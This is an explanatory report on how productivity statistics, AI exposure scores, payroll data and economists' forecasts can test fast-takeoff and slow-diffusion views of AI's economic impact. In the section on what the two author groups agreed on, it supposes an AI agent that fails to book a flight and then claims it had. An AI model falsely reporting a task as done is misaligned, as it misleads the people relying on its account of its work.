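# Productivity Statistics and Early Job Effects as Tests of How Fast AI Will Transform the Economy

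## The dispute and the statistics used to judge it

Artificial intelligence improved very quickly between 2023 and 2026, and economists and AI researchers disagree about how soon that improvement will change the wider economy. Some expect a transformation within years, while others expect it to take decades, as it did with electricity and computers. Both positions have implications for how much people produce and what work they do. Governments have long measured these things, so national statistics on productivity and jobs have become the obvious evidence for judging the dispute.

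Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, set out the fast-takeoff view in April 2025 as a dated story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, which builds AI systems chiefly to speed up its own research. That research then produces better systems, which speed it up further. In the scenario, the early research assistants make the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster, and by March 2027 a workforce of 200,000 automated coders has quadrupled its pace. On this view, the decisive event happens inside a laboratory, and the wider economic effects follow later but quickly. The authors expect superhuman AI to have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had.

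Less than two weeks later, two Princeton computer scientists published the best-known statement of the slow-diffusion view, *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). They argue that transformative effects will unfold "on the timescale of decades". They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of useful applications and from adoption by people and organisations, and they think each runs at its own speed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everybody can see the drawbacks of the delay. They also distinguish deployment from diffusion, because hundreds of millions of people can get access to a new capability overnight and hardly use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day.

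Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI research to keep progressing, but they expect its effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly. An impressive new model is therefore not evidence against their view. Benchmark scores can't settle much either. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, members of both groups jointly write that they expect AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They disagree about how much of the real work AI will then do. That leaves economic statistics, which should eventually look very different depending on which view is right.

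The disagreement in the joint essay is about strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups agree that AI will spread fairly gradually until such a system exists, and both think it probably won't exist before 2029. At a workshop in July 2025, some of them spent two days looking for a strongly held disagreement about the near term and were surprised to find none. An unremarkable productivity figure for 2026 is therefore weaker evidence against the fast-takeoff view than it first appears. The essay ends by calling for metrics that could show in advance which of the two futures is coming.

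### Productivity and annualised rates

Labour productivity is real output divided by hours worked. Statisticians value real output at constant prices, so inflation alone cannot raise it. Suppose a small economy produces $8,000 worth of goods and services in 100 hours of work, or $80 an hour. A year later it produces $8,282 worth in 101 hours, or $82 an hour. Output has grown by 3.5% and hours by 1%, so labour productivity has grown by roughly the difference, 2.5%.

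The standard source for US output per hour is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a quarterly release whose headline figure covers businesses outside farming. The hours include those worked by employees, owners and unpaid family workers. The ratio does not identify the cause of a change. Output per hour can rise because people work with better software, a company bought more machines, or firms shed their least productive staff in a recession.

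Economists take out the machines by calculating total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × hours growth)

If the small economy's stock of buildings, machines and software grows by 4%, and capital receives 40% of income and labour 60%, TFP growth is 3.5 − 1.6 − 0.6, or 1.3%. The other 1.2 points of labour productivity growth came from giving each worker more equipment. The distinction matters during an AI investment boom because a country can raise output per hour by installing many more servers without using its labour and capital more efficiently. But TFP is calculated as a remainder, so it includes any error in measuring output, hours or capital. The Bureau also publishes it only once a year, so most public debate relies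 on labour productivity.

An annualised rate is how much productivity would grow in a year if it kept growing at one quarter's pace. If productivity grows by a fraction *q* in a quarter, the annualised rate is (1 + *q*)⁴ − 1. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put annualised productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 4.9%, so output per hour was only about 1.2% higher than in the second quarter. Output per hour rose by 2.4% over the year to that quarter, so the third quarter contributed about as much as the previous three combined.

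Annualising also multiplies errors. The Bureau's preliminary figure for the same quarter was 3.6%. The revision changed estimated growth between July and September by only about 0.3 percentage points, but it moved the annualised figure by 1.3 points. A single quarter's annualised figure is therefore weak evidence for or against an AI boom. The change from the same quarter a year earlier is less striking but safer to use.

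### Which jobs count as exposed to AI

None of these productivity figures shows AI's contribution separately. To look for an effect on jobs, researchers need to distinguish the occupations most exposed to AI from those barely exposed. They use AI exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. There are two main ways to make these scores.

One starts from what the technology could do. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, took 19,265 tasks from O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of what people do in 1,016 occupations. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 model judged whether a language model could cut the time a person needs for each piece of work by at least half, with no loss of quality. If the model alone would do it, the task counted as directly exposed (E1). If it would take additional software built on top of the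 model, the task went into a second category (E2). Everything else counted as unexposed. The score that most later studies use, called beta, is

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

where E1 and E2 are the shares of an occupation's tasks in each category. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, three of them in E1 and four in E2, scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The half weight reflects the extra investment that the software would require. On this measure 19% of US workers were in occupations with more than half their tasks exposed.

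A beta score is a judgement about feasibility, and the raters knew language models better than they knew most of the occupations. With the beta weighting, GPT-4 and the humans agreed on about two thirds of labels. Barbers were rated as having reasonably high exposure, which Eloundou and colleagues found curious. More important for the argument about jobs, the score does not distinguish between helping a worker and replacing one. If an accountant finishes a report in half the time, she may win more clients or a colleague may be laid off, and beta is the same in both cases. The researchers also did not forecast when anyone would adopt the technology, and the ratings date from 2023, before AI agents could work through long tasks on their own.

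The other approach starts from what people do with AI. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) launched the Anthropic Economic Index, named after the company that makes Claude. They used an automated tool to match a million Claude conversations to O*NET tasks without exposing users' chats. In about 36% of occupations, they found some use in at least a quarter of tasks, but in only about 4% did they find it in three quarters or more.

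Because they had the conversations, they could also sort use into two kinds. Automating use replaces a person's work on a task, as when someone hands over a document for formatting or pastes in one error message after another until the program runs. Complementary use, which Anthropic calls "augmentation", helps the person do the task, such as by refining a marketing plan with them over several rounds, explaining something, or checking a database query they wrote. In the first sample, 43% of conversations were automating and 57% were complementary.

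That split is less reliable than it looks because it depends on which product the researchers sample. When Anthropic first examined traffic from businesses that connect their own software to Claude, 77% of it was automation, compared with about half on the chat site. The original paper had excluded business customers, whose hiring decisions are at issue. By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) conceded that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture" how people use AI. The typical chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical session that produced one in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, contained a single human prompt.

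Usage records have other gaps. They cover one company's customers, and computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude use but only 4% of US jobs. A question about nutrition may come from a dietitian or from somebody on a diet, so it isn't necessarily for work. Handa and colleagues also couldn't see what users did with the answers, so a draft that a user threw away counts the same as one that went to a client.

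Using both scores is sensible because their faults are mostly different. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the most-discussed US study of young workers, uses both. It ranks occupations by beta and divides them into five groups, then uses the Anthropic records to test whether automating and complementary uses of AI are associated with different job trends. But both scores rely on O*NET's fixed list of tasks, so neither can measure new kinds of work that AI creates.

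### Where the US numbers come from

An exposure score is useful only when compared with employment figures for the same occupations, and the United States has no ideal source of those figures. An ideal source would be published quickly, identify each worker's age and occupation, and draw on employers' records instead of people's memories. Each of the main sources lacks at least one of these features.

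| Source | What it counts | Size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly productivity release | Real output and hours worked in nonfarm business | Roughly three quarters of GDP | No detail on occupation, age or AI use; later revisions |
| Current Population Survey (CPS), monthly | People in work, unemployed or outside the labour force, with age and occupation | About 60,000 households a month | Few young workers in any one group of occupations |
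| American Community Survey (ACS), yearly | Employment, age, occupation and education | About 3.5 million addresses a year | One reading a year, published well after the fact |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) | Jobs, hires and separations, from employers' filings for state unemployment insurance | About 95% of private-sector jobs | Industry but no occupation; slow to appear |
| Private payroll records (ADP) | Full-time jobs and pay, with age and job title | 3.5 to 5 million workers a month in the main study | Client firms only; about 30% of job titles missing |

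The QWI comes closest to a full count, but it doesn't record occupations, so it doesn't separate programmers from receptionists at the same software company. The household surveys do record occupations, but one month of the CPS includes so few people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs that chance alone can change the result substantially.

This makes payroll records appealing. ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers, gave Brynjolfsson and colleagues monthly records from a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The size of the dataset is a great advantage, but larger firms and AI-exposed occupations are over-represented. The fixed set also excludes every firm that opened or closed during that period, and firms that survive tend to grow faster than the rest. When a job title is missing, the researchers fill it in from the same worker's nearest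 available record where possible. They report that this makes little difference to the main patterns.

### How jobs can disappear without layoffs

Much of the public discussion of AI's effect on jobs focuses on layoffs and the unemployment rate. Both can stay flat while employers stop hiring newcomers into an occupation. Employment rises with hires and falls with separations, which occur when people quit, retire or lose their jobs, so an employer can reduce its staff without layoffs by not replacing people who leave.

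Suppose a group of firms employs 1,000 customer-service workers aged 22 to 25. Each month about 2% of them turn 26 and leave the age group, and another 2% move to other jobs. The firms keep the number steady by hiring 40 young people a month. If they cut hiring to 30 a month, after a year they will employ about 900 workers in that age group, 10% fewer, without having dismissed anyone. The same cut would take longer to show among workers in their forties, because firms hire fewer of them and a smaller share age out of the wider age band each month.

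The young people whom the firms did not hire may not be counted as unemployed either. The official definition covers only people who have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks. A graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed, and one who goes back to university without looking for work counts as outside the labour force. Even if 100,000 of them did become unemployed, that would add only about 0.06 percentage points to the unemployment rate, in a labour force of some 170 million. The Bureau publishes the rate in steps of 0.1 points, which is larger than that increase.

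Employers describe something similar. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports few layoffs but reduced hiring, based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Because the vendor interviewed only its own customers, the results don't show how common this pattern is across the economy. They do show some managers adjusting by hiring less, as the arithmetic allows. Measuring how many others are doing the same requires records that count hires separately from departures, as the QWI does, or that follow the same workers and firms month after month, as payroll data do.

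## What fast-takeoff and slow-diffusion authors expect for growth and jobs

Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*, the best-known fast-takeoff scenario, describes surprisingly little disruption outside the AI industry in 2026. By the end of that year in the scenario, AI "has started to take jobs, but has also created new ones". Junior software engineers are in trouble because AI can do everything that a computer science degree teaches, while people who know how to manage and check teams of AIs earn a lot of money. The stock market has risen 30% over the year. The Defense Department has started buying services from OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, but the department's bureaucracy slows the work. Many people fear that the next wave of AI will take their jobs, and 10,000 people protest in Washington.

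The effects on jobs grow in 2027 but fall well short of a collapse. In July, OpenBrain releases a cheap model that is better than the typical OpenBrain employee, and companies almost stop hiring programmers. By late 2027, AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. Yet unemployment has risen by only about one percentage point in twelve months, and economists still disagree about AI's effects. Both figures can be right only if most people whose work AI takes over are not counted as unemployed. If 20 million Americans had remote jobs in 2024, AI would be doing the work of 5 million of them, whereas one point of unemployment is about 1.7 million people. The other 3.3 million would have found new work or stopped looking.

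AI 2027 gives no GDP or productivity figures in its scenario through September 2027, so its economic predictions are mostly about jobs and share prices. Its authors consider their forecasts through the end of 2026 much better grounded than the later ones, because the earlier forecasts largely extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. During 2027, the scenario's AIs go from doing most of an OpenBrain research engineer's job to beating people at every task. The authors think this could happen up to about five times faster or slower, and at the slow end it would take until the end of 2031.

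### Why the acceleration starts inside AI companies

The most extreme numbers in *AI 2027* describe OpenBrain's own research. In June 2027 the company makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month, and by September it makes that much every week. Algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The rest comes from additional computing power, which keeps growing at its normal speed, so the tenfold speed-up in June makes overall AI progress about five times faster.

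Very little of this would appear in national statistics at first, because other employers could not use OpenBrain's best models to replace workers. OpenBrain keeps those models to itself because it wants to use them for research and considers them dangerous. In May 2027 it still has not released the model it was training in January, which Kokotajlo and colleagues describe as giving the government "some breathing room before any job loss".

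The company also uses most of its computing power internally. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, projects that by the end of 2027 the leading AI company will use 35% of its computing power for research experiments, 20% for generating training data, 20% for training runs and 5–10% for running the AI researchers. About 20% will be left for serving customers.

Research that a company does for its own use is also hard to value. National accountants generally count it at what it costs, so if the same budget produces ten times as many discoveries, measured output stays the same until the company sells something based on them.

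Even the leading company's sales would be small compared with the economy. Dean expects its revenue to reach an annual rate of $50 billion by the end of 2026, which is less than 0.2% of US GDP (roughly $30 trillion), even if every dollar counted as American output. Dean projects that revenue will roughly triple each year, and another tripling in 2027 would add revenue equal to about 0.3% of GDP.

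Investment is the exception. Dean projects that worldwide spending on AI datacentres will rise from $600 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2027. If the United States got all of the $400 billion increase and made everything at home, its GDP would rise by about 1.3%. The real contribution would be smaller because some of the datacentres are abroad, most of the advanced chips come from Taiwan, and GDP excludes imports. A construction boom would show that investors expect AI to be valuable, but not that AI has made the rest of the economy more productive, and it would also be compatible with the slow-diffusion view.

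The fast-takeoff authors have also moved their dates back since publishing *AI 2027* in April 2025. At that time, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and his co-authors Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen both had 2031. By November 2025 the medians were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. In July 2026 their team, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments deliberately delay superintelligence until 2040. They present it as a recommendation, not a prediction, but say that without government action superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, compared with December 2027 in *AI 2027*. On their current view, the job losses dated to late 2027 should probably move back by a few years as well.

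### Why the slow-diffusion authors expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring gradual, year-on-year economic growth, as electricity and the internet did. In the joint essay in Asterisk, they predict that people will outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical ones after the Industrial Revolution, but that people would still have a lot to do, including controlling the AI systems and deciding how to use them.

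Slow-diffusion authors base their argument on the difference between doing a task in a test and doing a job. A model may solve isolated software problems, such as those in the SWE-Bench benchmark, better than any programmer and still be unable to replace a software engineer. Real work includes many different rare situations, and a system that handles typical cases very well can still fail in the worst cases in ways that no human would. This may not matter much if a person can easily check the output. Where mistakes are serious or hard to notice, an organisation has to keep people involved until it trusts the system, and it has to build the interfaces and procedures that make the system useful.

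Narayanan and Kapoor also think that this limits the development of AI itself. They expect that strong AGI will require systems to learn from use in the real world, and that training ever larger models in a laboratory won't be enough. This learning will take time because faster computers don't make institutions such as hospitals and courts run faster. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think that automated research could get around most such limits. This disagreement is the main reason the two groups draw such different conclusions about the 2030s from the same rapid improvement in AI.

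The slow-diffusion view is vague about how much AI will raise growth. Narayanan and Kapoor's joint essay gives no growth rate, and the technologies it compares AI to allow for a substantial increase. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Goldman Sachs economists expected about 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade once adoption is widespread, roughly the boost that followed the electric motor and the personal computer. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected only 0.07 points. Both estimates are compatible with AI being a normal technology. A productivity boom in the 2030s would therefore not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, but a large one caused by AI in 2026 would have come much earlier than they expect.

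### What the two groups agreed on

Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought the two groups together and wrote the first draft of the joint essay, which appeared in November 2025. The authors expect AI to remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists, because a system that automates one task leaves others undone. People who did the automated task can usually switch to something else, and the unautomated parts of a process hold back the rest. For the same reasons, the authors expect partial automation to speed up AI research, but not dramatically.

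In a qualifying footnote, the fast-takeoff authors say they think AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI if it matches top humans in most jobs long before it matches them in nearly all. Large economic effects could therefore come before strong AGI, although the authors do not say how large.

Both groups expected the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website by the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time, but an AI might get lost in the website, fail to book anything and then claim that it had. Kokotajlo's group thinks developers will plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

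The authors shared a prediction that AI would not be discovering new science independently by early 2029, but it was already doing so in mathematics in 2026. Their employment forecast is separate and may still turn out to be right.

Kokotajlo's group accepted the statement about 2029 "only barely", Asterisk reports. Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI is 2030, so he must consider an arrival before 2029 quite possible. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the statement without difficulty because they don't expect strong AGI any time soon.

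Once strong AGI exists, workers can no longer count on switching to tasks they do better than AI. Such a system would by definition learn new tasks at least as well as the best people. Both groups agree that the result would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their framework has failed or is no longer useful. They also say that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves recursively, with each generation building a better one. Events inside AI companies are therefore important evidence for both groups.

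### What economists and other forecasters expect

Neither group of authors forecasts GDP, productivity or labour force participation. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts of all three from a larger group of people for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the survey.

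The final sample contained 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Karger and colleagues had invited 4,866 experts, so only a small minority took part. The participating economists were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers gave more weight to the under-represented groups, which changed the results little, but weighting can't correct for every way people willing to spend eight hours on a survey may be unusual.

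Respondents judged how likely AI was to reach each of three levels of capability by the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that would take five days. With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. The levels describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, not how many companies use it. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%.

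Despite expecting considerable progress in AI, the median economist predicted GDP growth of only 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2029, close to the 2.4% average of the previous five years. The other groups predicted almost the same. The economists' forecast was still higher than most of the government and private forecasts that the researchers used for comparison, eight of nine of which were between 1.9% and 2.1%. Economists expected TFP to grow by 1.2% a year, up from about 1%, and labour productivity to grow by 2.0% a year, practically unchanged.

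The forecasts for jobs were similarly undramatic. The participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025. The median economist expected it to fall to 61% by the beginning of 2030, and most of that decline comes from an ageing population and other causes unrelated to AI. The median forecast for unemployment was 5%. For people aged 20 to 24 it was 9.5%, well within the historical range.

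Economists mainly attributed the gap between impressive AI and ordinary growth to slow, uneven adoption, and many mentioned electricity, cars and personal computers. They also pointed to trade wars, lower immigration and shortages of energy and chips. Much of this reasoning is similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

Karger and colleagues then asked what would happen if AI progressed rapidly. Economists' median forecast for growth in 2025–2029 rose to 3.3% a year, and for total factor productivity growth to 2.0%. They expected labor force participation to fall to about 59% by 2030 and unemployment to be 6%. These would be large changes, but the United States has seen similar figures before.

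The growth forecast for the late 2020s is a poor test of the fast-takeoff view because it is a five-year average, and most or all of those years might pass before AI reaches the rapid level, which could happen as late as the end of 2030. The forecasts for the 2040s are a better test. Fifteen years after AI has surpassed people at most tasks, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5% a year, less than the 4.1% average between 1951 and 1973. The AI experts' median is 5.3%. No group's median comes near the 30% that some researchers consider possible. By 2050, economists expect labor force participation to fall to 55%, and the researchers attribute about half of the decline, equivalent to around 10 million jobs, to AI.

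Even if AI becomes as capable as fast-takeoff authors expect, most economists do not think an economic explosion will follow. However, the survey displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have kept too close to it. The survey's description of rapid progress is also milder than the superintelligence in *AI 2027*. Economists were also very uncertain about their forecasts. For 2025–2029, the typical economist's 10th-to-90th-percentile range for growth under rapid progress was 1.2% to 5.5%.

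### Disagreement about AI or about economics

The largest of the 14 estimates Cunningham collected comes from a model by the research group Epoch AI, in which growth reaches 30% a year. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that the difference between the highest and lowest such forecasts would be worth nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. Cunningham's explanation for most of this difference is that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," a passage Karger and colleagues quote. On this reading, forecasters broadly agree about what very capable AI would do to an economy but disagree about whether it will arrive.

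Karger and colleagues tested this explanation on their own respondents and reached the opposite conclusion. They started from a standard way of dividing up variation:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

Y is GDP growth and S is the rate of AI progress. The first term on the right measures how much growth varies when AI progress is held fixed. The second measures how much expected growth varies with AI progress. The researchers then split each term into each economist's own uncertainty and differences between economists. The shares below are for growth in the years to 2030.

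| Source of variation | Each economist's own uncertainty | Differences between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at a given rate of AI progress | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| The rate of AI progress | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the variation in the forecasts is uncertainty. The differences between economists come far more from their views on how a given level of AI would affect growth than from their views on how quickly AI will improve. Results from a separate panel of experts are consistent with this. In February 2026 its members gave rapid progress a higher probability than Karger's respondents had, but their economic forecasts were hardly different.

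The division is imperfect. It compares rapid progress with slow and moderate progress combined, so disagreement over whether progress will be slow or moderate counts as disagreement about economics. The median growth forecasts for those two cases are 2.0% and 2.6%, and economists' probabilities vary widely, but a rough calculation from these figures suggests that this explains only a point or two of the 16.1%. A bigger problem is that "rapid" has no upper limit. One economist may be thinking of excellent office software and useful robots, and another of a system that outthinks all of humanity. If they predict different growth rates, the difference also counts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues accept that this could happen, but they think its effect was limited, based on respondents' written explanations.

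The two conclusions may also both be right, because they describe different people. The survey explains disagreement among the economists surveyed, few of whom hold anything like the fast-takeoff view. Three quarters of them gave rapid progress a probability of 20% or less. Cunningham compared published forecasts, some of which assume that AI will eventually do nearly all human work.

According to the joint essay, the two kinds of disagreement are hard to separate. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a property of a system and its environment together. If AI can become fully capable only through wide use, slow adoption also slows AI progress.

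### Predictions of mass unemployment

Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, which would put 17 to 34 million Americans out of work. That is much higher than the economists' median forecast of 6% for 2030 or the AI experts' median of 8% for 2050, both of which assume rapid AI progress. Amodei's claim is more useful than most warnings about jobs because it has a number and a deadline. But he said that this *could* happen, so unemployment of 5% in 2030 wouldn't show that he was wrong to consider it a serious risk.

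Citrini Research, a financial analysis firm, published the most widely read scenario of this kind, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, in February 2026. The thought experiment is written as if from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2%. In the scenario, the trouble begins with a wave of white-collar layoffs in early 2026 (Gizmodo, *An AI Thought Experiment on Substack Is Sending The Stock Market Spiraling*). Displaced office workers then move into lower-paid jobs and manual trades, which pushes wages down there too, and the economy is in recession by mid-2027 (Euronews, 2026). AI creates some new jobs, but they pay a fraction of what the old ones did.

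In Citrini's story, unlike in *AI 2027*, the damage comes from ordinary companies replacing office workers very quickly, and AI does not have to take over AI research first. This contradicts both groups behind the joint essay, who expect companies to hand work over to AI gradually until strong AGI exists. Axios (2026), in *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*, doubted that companies could cut staff so fast, or that Washington would let unemployment rise without acting aggressively.

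The scenario is still useful for interpreting statistics, because in it productivity booms while people lose their jobs. Citrini calls the result "ghost GDP", output that statisticians count but that doesn't circulate through the wider economy. Strong productivity figures would then be no evidence that workers were doing well.

Few of these predictions include numbers for both output and jobs. The growth rates in the table are annual averages for the five years before the date shown.

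| Source | Date | Output and productivity | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, scenario | Late 2026 | No GDP or productivity figure; stock market up 30% in the year | Turmoil for junior software engineers; no figure |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, scenario | Late 2027 | No GDP or productivity figure through September | AI does 25% of 2024's remote jobs; unemployment up about 1 point in a year |
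| Narayanan and Kapoor, in the joint essay | Over decades | Gradual growth; no figure | People better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years |
| Both groups, in Asterisk | Early 2029 | No figure | People still do most jobs; no figure |
| Economists in Karger and colleagues, overall forecast | 2030 | GDP growth 2.5%; TFP growth 1.2% | Participation 61%; unemployment 5% |
| The same economists, if AI progress is rapid | 2030 | GDP growth 3.3%; TFP growth 2.0% | Participation about 59%; unemployment 6% |
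| The same economists, if AI progress is rapid | 2050 | GDP growth 3.5%; TFP growth 2.5% | Participation 55%; unemployment 6% |
| Amodei, cited by Karger and colleagues | By 2030 | Not part of their citation | Unemployment could reach 10–20% |
| Citrini thought experiment, described by Gizmodo | June 2028 | Productivity booming | Unemployment 10.2% |

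## How time saved on tasks becomes national productivity

Economists with the more cautious growth forecasts mostly use the same short calculation, which multiplies the amount of work AI affects by how much it saves on that work. Redoing the calculation with other numbers shows which assumptions keep the result small.

### The calculation behind cautious forecasts

The calculation rests on Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

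TFP gain ≈ affected tasks' share of the economy × average cost saving on those tasks

Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 10% of an economy's costs and new software makes it 20% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output for 2% less, so total factor productivity rises by about 2%. The gain stays small as long as bookkeeping is a small part of the economy, however good the software is.

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applied the theorem using four inputs. Acemoglu took 19.9% of tasks to be exposed to AI, based on Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. He assumed businesses would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which is 4.6% of all tasks. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, so it is at best a rough guide to language models. He put the saving on labour at 27%. Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of the exposed tasks, so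 the saving on their total cost is about 15%.

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

The result is a TFP gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early experiments studied tasks that AI learns easily, where success is simple to measure. When he allows for harder tasks, such as finding the cause of a patient's cough, he lowers the estimate to less than 0.53%.

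AI would have to affect 46% of all tasks to make the gain ten times as large, or 7%, if the share of labour saved on each task stayed the same. That is more than twice the share of tasks that Acemoglu considers exposed. Raising only the labour saving would not be enough, because the saving would have to exceed 100%. The gain would also reach 7% if businesses automated all the tasks he already considers exposed and saved 63% of the labour on them.

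| Assumption | Share of all tasks affected | Labour saved on them | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 27% | 0.7% |
| AI does the same tasks with no labour | 4.6% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Businesses automate every exposed task | 19.9% | 27% | 3.1% |
| Ten times as many tasks | 46% | 27% | 7.1% |
| Every exposed task and a larger saving | 19.9% | 63% | 7.1% |

Other economists have used much the same arithmetic and obtained larger gains than Acemoglu. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel chose different values for his inputs and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, according to Cunningham. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek assumed that AI would make cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work was 60% of the economy, which gives a gain of 18%. Acemoglu's forecast is low mainly because he expects businesses to automate few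 tasks, not because of the formula itself.

### What experiments show about the savings

Acemoglu's 27% is now dated. It comes from two 2023 studies, one of call-centre workers and one of people doing writing tasks. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) describes a later experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks that took 26 minutes on average, either unaided or with one of 13 language models assigned at random. People with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute, which means they worked faster, since the pay per task was fixed. Each year of progress in the models cut task time by another 8%. The gain was small and statistically insignificant on tasks that involved several steps in other software, but participants had only a chat window and could not use AI agents.

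Merali then put the results into Acemoglu's formula and concluded that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% in a decade:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.199

The experiment explains only a small part of the difference from Acemoglu's 0.7%. Merali leaves out the 23%, assuming AI is cheap enough to make every exposed task worth automating. Merali also uses a gain in speed, 1.751, where the formula requires a cost saving. Working 2.75 times as fast cuts the time spent on a task by 64%. With a 64% saving the formula gives 7.2%, and restoring the 23% as well lowers the result to 1.7%.

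Even the 7.2% is approximate, because Hulten's theorem is most accurate for small changes. When a task becomes much cheaper, businesses may do more of it. If they did enough more to keep spending the same share of their costs on it, the gain would be about 12%.

Short tasks set by researchers may not resemble a normal working day, so METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which experienced programmers did their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers, who listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time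 by 20%.

That result is also dated, since it concerns tools from February to June 2025. METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part before (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the 47 newcomers (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase), so neither result rules out zero effect.

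METR considers the follow-up unreliable and thinks it probably understates how much AI helps. Many developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who joined, 30–50% held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the cases in which AI helps most.

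The newest experiment avoids this by giving every participant AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a language model. Some used Claude Opus 4.6 and others used the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This shows how quickly any estimate of time saved can go out of date, although the pilot covered a single task and didn't measure the gain over working without AI.

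### What workers report

Experiments cover few occupations, so economists also ask workers how much time they save. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the main US survey, which uses a representative sample of adults aged 18 to 64. Workers who used generative AI for their job in the previous week estimate how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), they reported that users saved 5.4% of their work hours, which suggested a 1.1% gain in productivity for the whole workforce.

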